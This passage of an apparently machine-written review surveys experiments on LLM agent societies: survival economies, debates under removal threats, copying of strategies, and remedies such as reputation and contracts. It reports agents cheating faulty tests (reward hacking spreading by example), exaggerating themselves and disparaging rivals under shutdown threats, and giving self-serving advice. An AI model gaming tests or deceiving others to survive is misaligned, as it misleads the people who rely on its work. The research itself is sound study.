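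**No discussion.** Without the morning discussion, agents chose the same job as another agent about 21 times per run, compared with 13 in the competitive baseline and 9 in the cooperative one, so the discussion clearly helped them avoid choosing the same jobs. But it used a lot of energy, because every agent had to write advice for all five. In the competitive version, dropping it cut daily energy use by about a third for three of the models and by half for Qwen3.5-9B. Agents stayed active longer and probably earned more without it, so the discussion used more energy than it gained them.

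In this variant, the cooperative groups did at least as well as the competitive ones. Qwen3-8B survived every cooperative run and earned 1.26 units for each unit it used. A prosocial goal is therefore not harmful in itself. It reduced output in the baseline because thinking used so much energy that two of the five members heavily drained the others' energy.

Agents that couldn't see past results chose hard jobs in 57 percent of attempts instead of 38 percent in the competitive version, and in 58 percent instead of 36 percent in the cooperative one. Their outcomes varied more as a result. In the cooperative version, every model shut down in at least one run. Agents normally seem to use their past failures to choose jobs they can do.

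With the number of jobs halved to six, the three small models still survived every competitive run and earned more than they spent. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, did so even in the cooperative version. But six jobs are still enough for five agents to have one each, so the agents had less choice of work but no real shortage. Hansen and colleagues suggest that the shorter list may have made the decision easier, since agents spent less energy on choosing.

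### Sabotage and self-serving advice

In the last variant, an agent could spend 10 units to sabotage a job, so that anyone who solved it earned nothing. Only Qwen3-8B did this, four times in total, all in the competitive version.

This is weak evidence of goodwill, because a selfish agent that understood the rules would also avoid sabotage. A saboteur uses its action for the day, giving up the chance to earn up to 800 units, and gets no energy from a rival's failure. In Gathering, by contrast, removing a rival left more apples for the attacker. A stronger test would make sabotage profitable, for example by giving the saboteur the reward that the others lose.

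Agents can give bad advice without using up an action. In the competitive version, they more often recommended the same job to several others while avoiding it themselves, which would make those others split the reward. They also sometimes advised others to donate to them. Such a request can be reasonable when the goal is the group's total, because the agent may have a good use for the energy, but it is harder to defend when each agent is supposed to maximise its own. Agents asking for donations could also falsely claim to be poor, as happened in the simulated towns of Emergence World.

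The motive behind the conflicting recommendations is less clear. An agent gains little by sending two rivals to the same job when twelve are available, and small models may lose track of what they have recommended to whom. The advice did little damage. Agents in the competitive baseline ignored every request for a donation, and they tended to follow their own recommendations more than agents in the cooperative version did.

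### Five runs and small models

Five runs per version is a small sample when results vary this much. Gemma4-E4B's earnings ratio fell from 1.39 to 0.71 in the cooperative version, a large drop compared with the variation between runs. Nemotron's fell from 1.13 to 0.91, which could easily be chance. Donors shut down in only three cases across ten runs of the two models concerned. The difference between no donations and about 13 per run is much more reliable.

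The finding that larger models are less efficient mostly reflects the particular models tested. Both of the larger ones belong to the Qwen family, so if Qwen models tend to reason at length, that would look like an effect of size. Without the size penalty, Qwen3.5-9B answered 56 percent of its medium jobs and 34 percent of its hard jobs correctly in the competitive version. At baseline prices, neither rate would have covered the cost of 10,000 tokens. A model that answered nearly all the hard questions correctly would make a large profit at the same price. But under the formula, a model with 100 billion parameters would spend 1,500 units on 10,000 tokens, more than any job pays. Whether large models are a burden on this society therefore depends as much on the chosen prices and rewards as on the models.

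Leading models may also be more generous without being told to help. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave an agent just enough computing time to finish its own work before a deadline, then added a second agent that couldn't start unless the first gave up places in the queue. Some agents gave up places without being instructed to care about the newcomer, Grok 4.3 most often. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 could step in when one agent was abusing another. It always did when this required little sacrifice, and did so less often as the sacrifice grew. Stronger models might therefore donate even in the competitive Energy Society, though none of these agents had to risk shutting down to help.

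### When only one agent can win

In the Energy Society, an agent can survive no matter how well the others do. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discuss a task over several rounds, each seeing what the others had proposed. In the competitive version, they told the agents that this was a zero-sum game with a single winner, that the loser "will be removed from the platform", and that their first priority was to complete the task.

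The threat made the answers worse. For search questions with a known answer, the table shows the share that were correct. For research proposals and persuasive essays, it shows a score from 0 to 1 for how well web search results supported the factual claims, as judged by another model.

| Task | Ordinary debate | With the threat | Threat and a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
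| Research proposals | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Agents under threat exaggerated the merits of their own proposals and disparaged those of others. The share of cases that drifted off topic rose from 15 to 81 percent in the essay task, but fell from 25 to 17 percent for research proposals. The drop in correct search answers was small compared with the loss of factual accuracy in the other two tasks.

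A judge that commented on the quality of each proposal made the agents less combative and improved their factual claims, but accuracy on the search questions fell to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge led agents to agree too soon, before trying the bolder guesses that hard questions need. In another variant, the agents voted one another out. They were less aggressive than under the threat alone, but they increasingly gave rivals bad reviews to protect themselves as the rounds went on.

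The comparison is between two kinds of debate, so it doesn't show that debate without a threat improves answers. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that ordinary debate can produce worse answers than one agent working alone, especially when the group includes a weaker model.

The prompt also combined removal with a contest that only one agent could win, so either could have caused the damage. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested the parts of such a prompt separately. Its agents chose memes to post and earned points for popularity. When the prompt added a rule that agents below a target score would be removed, the share of harmful memes rose from 29.6 to 38.8 percent, even when the language was calm. Threatening language without the rule had no clear effect, and neither did a higher target. The increase could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 percentage points, but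 it suggests that a specific rule about removal can change behaviour without any contest between agents. Posting harmful memes didn't help the agents survive, because those memes earned on average about half as many points as the best harmless ones.

The Energy Society can't show whether the danger of shutting down made its agents' answers better or worse, because no variant removed only that danger. It does show that competing agents can keep working productively under such a danger. The difference from Ma and colleagues' debates most likely comes from how agents earn their survival. In the Energy Society, an agent gets energy by answering correctly, and a rival's mistake helps it only when both have chosen the same job, because it then doesn't have to split the reward. In the debates, an agent could improve its chances just as well by making the others look worse.

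## Large populations that copy successful strategies

In the Energy Society, an agent shut down when it ran out of energy. When users copy whichever AI assistants earn the most, strategies spread or disappear instead of individual agents, and the strategy that spreads can leave everyone poorer.

### How copying can lower everyone's payoff

In a common model of copying, user *i* meets another user *k* at random, compares payoffs and adopts *k*'s strategy with probability

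1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*π*ₖ − *π*ᵢ))).

Here *π* is a user's payoff and *β* is the strength of selection. If *β* is 1, *i* copies *k* with a probability of 62 percent when *k* earns 0.5 more than *i*, and 38 percent when *k* earns 0.5 less. At *β* = 0 users ignore payoffs and copy half the time, while at a very high *β* they almost always copy a user who earns more.

For very large populations there is a simpler version, the replicator rule. It multiplies the share *x* of each strategy by that strategy's payoff and divides by the average payoff. Take the public goods game with groups of four and a factor of 2, and suppose that some players always cooperate, the rest always defect, and groups form at random. A cooperator then earns 0.5 + 1.5*x* on average and a defector 1 + 1.5*x*, where *x* is the share of cooperators. The population as a whole averages 1 + *x*. Starting from 90 percent cooperators,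 the rule gives:

| Generation | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.85 | 2.35 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 72% | 1.58 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| 10 | 35% | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.35 |
| 15 | 4% | 0.57 | 1.07 | 1.04 |

Defectors earn 0.5 more than cooperators in every generation, so they keep spreading. But a defector in generation 15 earns much less than a cooperator did at the start.

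Selection can do damage even if no agent is selfish. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) had 20 agents solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money, received 100 per answer, right or wrong, and paid 1 per token. The agents knew none of this and never learned whether their answers were correct. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new one, whose instructions were rewritten from those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

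At first the agents used 309 tokens per problem, a loss of about 209 a round, which bankrupts an agent in its fifth round. By the end they used 160 tokens, and accuracy had fallen from 37 to 10 percent. One surviving set of instructions included the line "Silence is mandatory". In a control condition, where the program removed agents at random, accuracy rose to 67 percent, so the rewriting didn't cause the decline. The agents in the Energy Society hardly changed how much they thought when the price of thinking changed, but this population came to think less, although no agent decided to. A market that pays in full for wrong answers is an extreme case, and most real customers would notice the errors.

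### Strategies written in advance

To study copying among hundreds of agents, Willis and colleagues had language models write the agents' strategies beforehand. They gave the model a description of a game and asked for a strategy with a certain attitude, such as "collective" or "exploitative". The model described the strategy in words, and a second step turned the description into code. With this method, simulating large groups takes little compute, and people can inspect a strategy before anyone uses it. But the agents can't talk to one another, and they can react only in ways the code provides for.

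Two strategies by Claude Haiku 4.5 for the public goods game, from a later version of the study, show how the dilemma can arise from such code. The collective strategy cooperates in the first round and then keeps cooperating as long as at least half of the other players did so in the previous round. The selfish one defects in the first two rounds and in the last. In between it cooperates some of the time, but only if at least two others have just cooperated. Running these rules by hand for 20 rounds in a group of four gives the following expected totals:

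| Group | Each selfish player | Each collective player |
|---|---|---|
| Four collective | – | 40 |
| One selfish, three collective | 45.75 | 34.25 |
| Four selfish | 20 | – |

The selfish strategy does well among cooperators because they tolerate one defector. It never cooperates among its own copies, since each waits for the others to begin.

The study includes two other games. In the collective risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half of the players contribute, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1. In the shared-resource game, each player takes either a modest amount or twice as much. If everyone takes the modest amount, the stock grows back completely, but if everyone takes double in even one round, the stock is permanently emptied.

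The February 2026 version tested six models, first in groups whose members all used strategies by the same model. In the public goods game, DeepSeek R1's groups did well even when every strategy was exploitative, but Claude Haiku 4.5's exploitative groups got the lowest possible payoff. Claude's collective strategies were the only ones to get the most out of the shared resource at every group size, provided that the whole group was collective. GPT 5 Mini did very badly in the collective risk game with 16 or more players. Some of its strategies assumed that players would take turns contributing, which the prompt had ruled out, and then punished other players for not doing so.

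In the shared-resource game, the older Llama 3.1 70b and Mistral 7b did better than Claude, Gemini and GPT unless most strategies were collective. Mistral's strategies were almost the same whichever attitude the prompt requested, so its "exploitative" agents weren't especially exploitative. A model that follows instructions better will also follow selfish instructions better, so this result doesn't mean that the newer models are more selfish by nature.

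### Why larger groups become selfish

Willis and colleagues' 512 simulated users then each chose a setup, which paired any of the six models with either attitude. In each generation, the users played in random groups of 4 or 64. The 64 most successful users kept their setup, and the rest copied others, with higher earners more likely to be copied. A tenth of the copies then changed at random. The table shows which setup was most common at the end of each of 100 simulations. Welfare is 0 percent at the worst possible total payoff and 100 percent at the best.

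| Game | Group size | Most common setup (simulations out of 100) | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | Exploitative Claude (100) | 20% |
| Public goods | 64 | Exploitative Claude (100) | 12% |
| Collective risk | 4 | Exploitative Claude (50), exploitative GPT (50) | 52% |
| Collective risk | 64 | Exploitative Claude (100) | 20% |
| Shared resource | 4 | Collective Gemini (91), GPT (8) or DeepSeek (1) | 73% |
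| Shared resource | 64 | Exploitative Claude (98), exploitative Gemini (2) | 5% |

The most common setup did not always take over the population. With groups of 4, no setup reached 75 percent of the population within 200 generations. With groups of 64, exploitative Claude passed 75 percent in every public goods simulation, after 14 generations on average.

The success of Claude's exploitative strategies depends on which models it competes with. The later version compares Claude Haiku 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. In groups of 64, GPT's selfish strategies were the most common in two of the three games. Larger groups reduced welfare just as clearly with these models. In a test with 16 games per generation, going from groups of 4 to groups of 64 reduced welfare from 63 to 4 percent in the public goods game, from 57 to 23 percent in the collective risk game and from 90 to 14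 percent in the shared resource game.

Cooperation declines faster in larger groups partly because each contributor to the public good gets back less of its contribution, half in a group of 4 but only 3 percent in a group of 64. In the replicator example, cooperators lose their majority after nine generations with groups of 4 and after five with groups of 64. A defector also does less harm to each of the others in a larger group. When one player takes double from a full shared resource, it gains the same 2 units in both group sizes, but the next round's stock is 16 percent smaller in a group of 4 and less than 1 percent smaller in a group of 64, so the others in the larger group can barely notice the loss and have little reason to respond.

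Small groups are also more likely to consist only of collective agents by chance. If half of the users have collective agents, about 1 in 16 random groups of 4 will consist only of collective agents, while a group of 64 practically never will. Willis and colleagues think that such groups explain much of the success of collective strategies in the small shared-resource games, because they earn far more than the rest and many users then copy them. In the public goods game, chance groups of unconditional cooperators can't make that strategy succeed, because the averages in the replicator example already include those groups and defectors still earn more.

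Cooperators can earn more than defectors in that game if they meet one another more often than they would by chance. Suppose each player has a probability *a* of joining a group made up entirely of its own type, and otherwise joins a random group. The value of *a* that cooperators need rises with group size. With a factor of 2, it must be above one third in groups of 4 and above 49 percent in groups of 64.

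### Generosity over ten generations

Before these large simulations, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested selection in a game played in pairs. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, a donor gives up part of its units and the recipient gets twice that amount. No two agents meet again, so a donor can't expect the recipient to return the favour. The donor sees how much the recipient gave in its previous turn as donor, how the recipient's partner in that turn had behaved before, and so on, going back up to three steps. Agents are prompted to maximise their own units and told that the best-performing half will survive. Six new agents replace the poorest six and write their strategies after reading those of the survivors. The experiment runs for ten generations.

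Of the three models, all from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Its average wealth rose over the generations and reached the thousands, out of a possible 30,720. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed in the hundreds, and some of its runs improved and then crashed. GPT-4o stayed in the tens and became less generous in all five runs. But Claude succeeded in only three of its five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50 to 54 percent of its units on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society needs a minimum of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish a threshold between 47 and 50 percent.

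Selection may not have caused the whole rise. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Each model may drift in its own direction when it rewrites a strategy. Removing agents at random, as in Pilgrim and colleagues' control condition, would separate this drift from selection. There is better evidence that information about others mattered, since Claude's cooperation grew less when donors could look back only one step instead of three.

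### A fishery with imitation and votes

*The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) combines copying with the need to eat. Ten agents fish from a lake that holds up to 300 fish, and each has to eat a fixed amount per round. Their prompt includes the warning "When your payoff becomes negative, you die." Agents can see how hard the others fish and how much they have, but they aren't told how the fish stock regrows. They can fine one another, and after each round they propose rules for the community and vote on one. According to the prompt, fining has a cost for the punisher, but the study's list of parameters sets this cost to zero.

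The lake's greatest sustainable yield is 15 fish a round in the harsh setting and 45 in the rich one. The researchers first simulated simple programs that copy richer neighbours using the same kind of rule as the formula above. Restrained groups lasted longer in the harsh setting. In the rich one, they sometimes starved while the lake was full of fish, so greedier groups outlasted them and mixed groups did best. It is unclear how much restraint and fines each contributed to these results, because the text describes the altruists as keener punishers while the parameter list has them punishing less.

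LLM agents read about their neighbours' efforts and earnings and may decide to imitate them, rather than copying numbers from one another. Each run of the fishing simulation lasted up to 50 rounds and ended early if the fish ran out or any agent starved. When fish regrew slowly, larger models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 lasted longer if their agents started with altruistic maxims, while smaller models failed early either way. When fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1's groups often survived to the end, while those of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30 rounds.

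When Gupta and colleagues switched off parts of the design, voting turned out to matter more than imitation:

| What agents could do | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither vote nor learn from others' success | 16.2 |
| Learn from others' success only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Vote only, selfish start | 38.2 |

The overall average was 21.0 rounds. Learning from successful neighbours barely helped alone, probably because the agent with the most fish this round is often the one depleting the lake. Voting makes the agents consider a rule for everyone instead of who is ahead. Voting alone didn't work for every model. GPT-4o's groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with it, compared with 32.3 for the other two models in this test. Each condition had ten trials, so the exact figures are uncertain. Some proposals went beyond catch limits. By round 40, DeepSeek-R1 agents were proposing that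 every villager pay part of its earnings into a common pool to keep the poorest alive.

### Rivalry between groups

Cooperation has survived the copying of successful strategies in small groups that shared a fragile resource, in populations whose agents started out generous and could see how others had behaved, and in fisheries where agents voted on a common rule. In each case, something offset the advantage of defecting. Designers can also offset it deliberately through reputation, punishment, or competition between groups. If a group's success depends on its combined score, an agent that exploits partners within the group weakens its own side.

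In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), Tonini and Galke had agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a tournament. They compared repeated encounters, competition between groups, and a combination of the two. The combination worked best for Qwen3 and Phi4, which cooperated a lot within their groups and were more willing to cooperate from the start. An earlier experiment with people in Papua New Guinea had a similar result. But the effect varied across models, which Tonini and Galke link to how well each model understands the tournament. Rivalry also supports cooperation only inside the group, so a higher cooperation rate there is weak evidence about the welfare of everyone in the tournament.

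### A crowded city where nobody dies

Large groups of agents don't always end up selfish if nothing selects for selfishness. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao placed 225 agents in a city of nine blocks with room for 50 each. Agents could move between blocks, but they couldn't die, and less successful ones weren't replaced. An agent's satisfaction was 2*ρ* if its block was up to half full and 1.5 − *ρ* if it was fuller, where *ρ* is the occupied share of the block. The best arrangement had 25 agents in every block, giving each a satisfaction of 1.

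The dilemma arises because a block that is slightly too full is more pleasant than one slightly too empty. Suppose one block has 20 agents and another has 30. An agent that moves from the emptier block to the fuller one raises its own satisfaction from 0.80 to 0.88. The 19 agents it leaves behind lose 0.04 each and its 30 new neighbours lose 0.02 each, so the city's total satisfaction falls by 1.28. A move in the opposite direction lowers the mover's satisfaction by 0.06 but raises the city's total by 1.32.

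The researchers use the label "Altruistic Optimizers" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models, which put the city first. They call o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B "Adaptive Egoists" because these models put themselves first by default but became much more altruistic when agents could post anonymous messages on a public board and like one another's posts.

The prompt asked every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the city's, so the altruism wasn't entirely spontaneous, but the results do show that models weigh the same two aims differently. Copying would put the altruists at a disadvantage. A user comparing the two movers in the example would see one agent go up to 0.88 and the other go down to 0.84, but couldn't see the 1.32 that the second had added to the city.

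### Cheating that spreads by example

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without a threat to their survival. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Agents could honestly report the problem or submit correct code that failed the test, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

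Most experiments used GPT-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could read a file with their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, 33 percent of the agents in teams cheated, although the file was still empty. Vaid traced the higher rate to one sentence in the team instructions that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With an empty file, 30 of 68 agents cheated when they were shown this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when they weren't.

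When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 percent when the file contained only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of example, because the teams produced their own files, and a team with no cheats to copy may have had a problem that was harder to cheat on. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

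The "accepted" label works like a high payoff in the imitation rule, since it shows which strategy succeeds. But success can't be the whole explanation. When an AI reviewer read the submissions, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows how to pass the test, which no honest program can do.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's example would spread. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of cheaters stayed at 12 percent.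 The results depended heavily on the task, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

Warnings worked much less well once a cheat had been accepted. In one team experiment, 82 percent of agents cheated after a warning when the file marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 percent when there was no label. Each of these teams ran on a single model, whereas some towns in Emergence World mix models.

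The habit of cheating seems to depend largely on what the agent itself has seen. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty file, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no cheat. But when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. Replacing the agent removed most of the bad influence because the new one hadn't seen the cheat succeed, whereas in Willis and colleagues' simulations, replacement spread selfish strategies because new agents copied the winners.

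## Reputation, sanctions and contracts as remedies

Selection spreads selfish strategies when a defector earns more than the cooperators it meets. Repeated play, reputation, punishment, mediation and binding contracts can all change what a defector earns, but LLM agents use some of them much better than others.

### How each remedy changes the payoffs

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player has 1 point and can give it up so that the other player gets 2. The table shows what player A earns under different rules. For repeated games, it gives expected totals when each round has an 80 percent chance of being followed by another.

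| Rule | A's choice | B cooperates or delegates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| | Defect | 3 | 1 |
| Repetition | Cooperate until B defects | 10 | 4 |
| | Always defect | 7 | 5 |
| Punishment | Cooperate and punish defectors | 2 | −1 |
| | Defect | 0 | 1 |
| Mediation | Delegate | 2 | 1 |
| | Defect | 1 | 1 |
| Contract | Cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| | Defect | 1 | 1 |

When the game is repeated, B also cooperates only until A defects. When one player punishes another, the punisher loses 1 point and the target loses 3. The mediator is a neutral program that chooses for players who delegate to it. It cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Under the contract, a player who defects against a cooperator gives that cooperator 2 points.

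Without a rule, defecting earns A one extra point whatever B does. Repetition and punishment make cooperation the best reply to a cooperator, but defection is still the best reply to a defector, so a group that starts out defecting can keep defecting. Delegating is never worse for A than defecting. Once both players have signed a contract, cooperating is better for A whatever B does, but they first have to agree on the contract.

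Reputation works like repeated interaction, except that the response to A's behavior comes from a new partner who knows A's record. If everyone defects against known defectors, the payoff calculation is the same. But the new partner has to judge whether A defected to exploit someone or to punish an earlier defector.

Each member of a group would rather leave punishment to others, a weakness the table does not show. After A defects, B has 0 points and drops to −1 by punishing. B gains nothing from this unless it changes someone's later behaviour. In a society where agents need a minimum to survive, a fine could also shut an agent down, although no agent in the experiments below can starve.

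If players copy whichever strategy earns more, cooperation spreads when cooperators earn more than constant defectors. With the same numbers and players meeting at random, conditional cooperators do so under repetition once they make up over a quarter of the population. Cooperators who punish defectors must make up more than half. Under the contract, cooperators earn more whatever their share.

### Which remedies worked in CoopEval

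Tewolde and colleagues tested these ideas, except punishment, on six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They prompted every agent to maximise its own points. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the agents played a three-player public goods game, in which contributions were multiplied by 1.5, and a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return. They also played the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets $2 more and the other $2 less, so each player gains by undercutting the other by a dollar until both are at $2.

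With repetition and reputation, agents saw up to three past rounds. One version of reputation showed only the partner's own record, and another also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. For mediation and contracts, each agent designed a proposal, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

Each score below is an average over all four games. 0 is what agents earn if everyone defects, and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after 1,000 steps of the replicator rule, as if users kept switching to the models that earned more.

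| Remedy | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a remedy, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games, and selection eliminated it. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection raised welfare instead. Reputation has no score after selection because its agents change partners every round, so there are no fixed pairings for calculating how each model would do in a different population.

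Part of the improvement comes from selection removing models that played badly. GPT-4o, for example, scored only 0.24 under mediation in the equal mix. It sometimes recognised that delegating was the best choice but still picked at random, to "stay unpredictable". The near-perfect scores show that cooperation is stable among these six models, but they don't show that it would survive a model trained to exploit the rules.

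Contracts also moved points between models. In the equal mix, Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments. Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice, scored 0.56. A group can therefore have a high average score while one of its members does poorly under the contracts.

The poor result for reputation is surprising, because all four remedies can in theory sustain cooperation among selfish players. The proof of this doesn't rule out that everyone keeps defecting, however. The agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. If a good record doesn't make partners more cooperative, a selfish agent has no reason to build one. Agents did even worse with the fuller record, perhaps because they had more history to interpret.

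### Reputation when agents can choose partners

Reputation worked much better in an earlier experiment. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave 20 GPT-4o mini agents a system called RepuNet. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words and scores it from −1 to 1. The agent also rates its own reputation, may gossip about the partner, and decides whether to stay linked to the partner for future encounters.

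The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join a voluntary energy-saving programme, and made investments in which a trustee could break its promise to share the proceeds. The table shows the share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
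| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Direct experience mattered far more than gossip, and about 90 percent of the gossip was positive. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut their links to defectors.

Partner choice may explain why reputation worked in Ren and colleagues' experiment but not in CoopEval. A CoopEval agent that meets a known defector can protect itself only by defecting, which damages its own record. Ren and colleagues' agents can cut the link instead, so defectors lose partners without other agents having to defect. But the experiment can't confirm this explanation, because no condition removes only the ability to cut links. Its agents also differed from CoopEval's in that some started out prosocial, and asking agents to rate their own reputation may have encouraged them to behave well.

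### A market that already worked

CoopEval's agents start from almost no cooperation, whereas *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) adds formal rules to a market where agents already have reason to cooperate. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 each produce one of three goods and lose 1 point per unit produced. They gain 3 points for each unit of the other two goods that they consume, so they have to trade. An agent can accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing in return.

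Agents traded only with a fixed set of neighbours, remembered every partner's record and could send public warnings, so the "communication only" baseline already included repeated interaction and informal reputation. Each run lasted 200 rounds. The researchers added saboteurs in three waves, until 16 of the 34 agents were saboteurs. These agents always cheated. The table shows the average total points per honest agent.

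| Added rule | Points | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 1,556 | +29% |
| Cutting and requesting links | 1,352 | +12% |
| Regulator with automatic fines | 1,288 | +7% |
| None (communication only) | 1,209 | – |
| Contracts | 1,130 | −7% |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | −9% |
| Complaints to a court | 852 | −30% |
| Costly punishment | 685 | −43% |

Each rule was run only once, so the smaller differences mean little. When Ng and Shen later replaced the simple saboteurs with LLM agents, the first and most naive version raised honest agents' earnings under mediation by 14 percent. Chance may well produce differences of that size. The most effective LLM saboteurs, which mixed real trades with made-up claims about partners' motives, reduced earnings by 13 percent.

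Contracts did best in CoopEval but fell below the baseline here, probably because they hindered trade. Agents had to propose, review and sign a contract for each exchange, and completed 2,717 trades versus 12,563 in the baseline. They also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. In CoopEval, by contrast, one agreement covers the whole game and payments are automatic. A trader that already expects its neighbour to deliver gains little from a contract, whereas delegating to the mediator takes one extra action and costs nothing.

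Ng and Shen attribute the failure of costly punishment to free-riding, since each agent leaves the punishing to others. Free-riding would explain why punishment didn't help, but not why it did harm. Punishment was already far behind in the first 50 rounds, before any saboteurs arrived, with 189 points compared with 318. More likely, agents wasted points punishing one another, traded less, or both.

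### Choosing a group that can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chooses between a group whose members can reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. It then contributes up to 20 tokens to its group's fund, which is multiplied by 1.6. A member of the sanctioning group can spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take away 3. Each agent earns 52 tokens a round if everyone contributes fully and 40 if nobody contributes.

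The prompt gives the agents no goal. In the table, a free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The models from o3-mini (high) down are reasoning models.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riders | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
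| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini (low) | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

People in the 2006 experiment that inspired the design contributed 18.3 tokens on average. They used punishment more than rewards, while every model used rewards more. The reasoning models contributed less than the others, and o1-mini's agents gave the standard argument for free-riding. One wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

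Contributions alone don't show how well a group did. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's wealth, so with the same contributions but no sanctions, o3-mini (high) would have earned about 47.5 tokens per agent. It earned 37, so punishment must have destroyed about ten tokens per agent in each round. The group would have earned more if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o almost never punished and earned the most, although Llama's agents contributed five tokens more.

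### Does reasoning make agents less cooperative?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from groups that mixed GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1. Reasoning reduced both cooperation and the punishment of free-riders, and groups earned less even when only some members reasoned.

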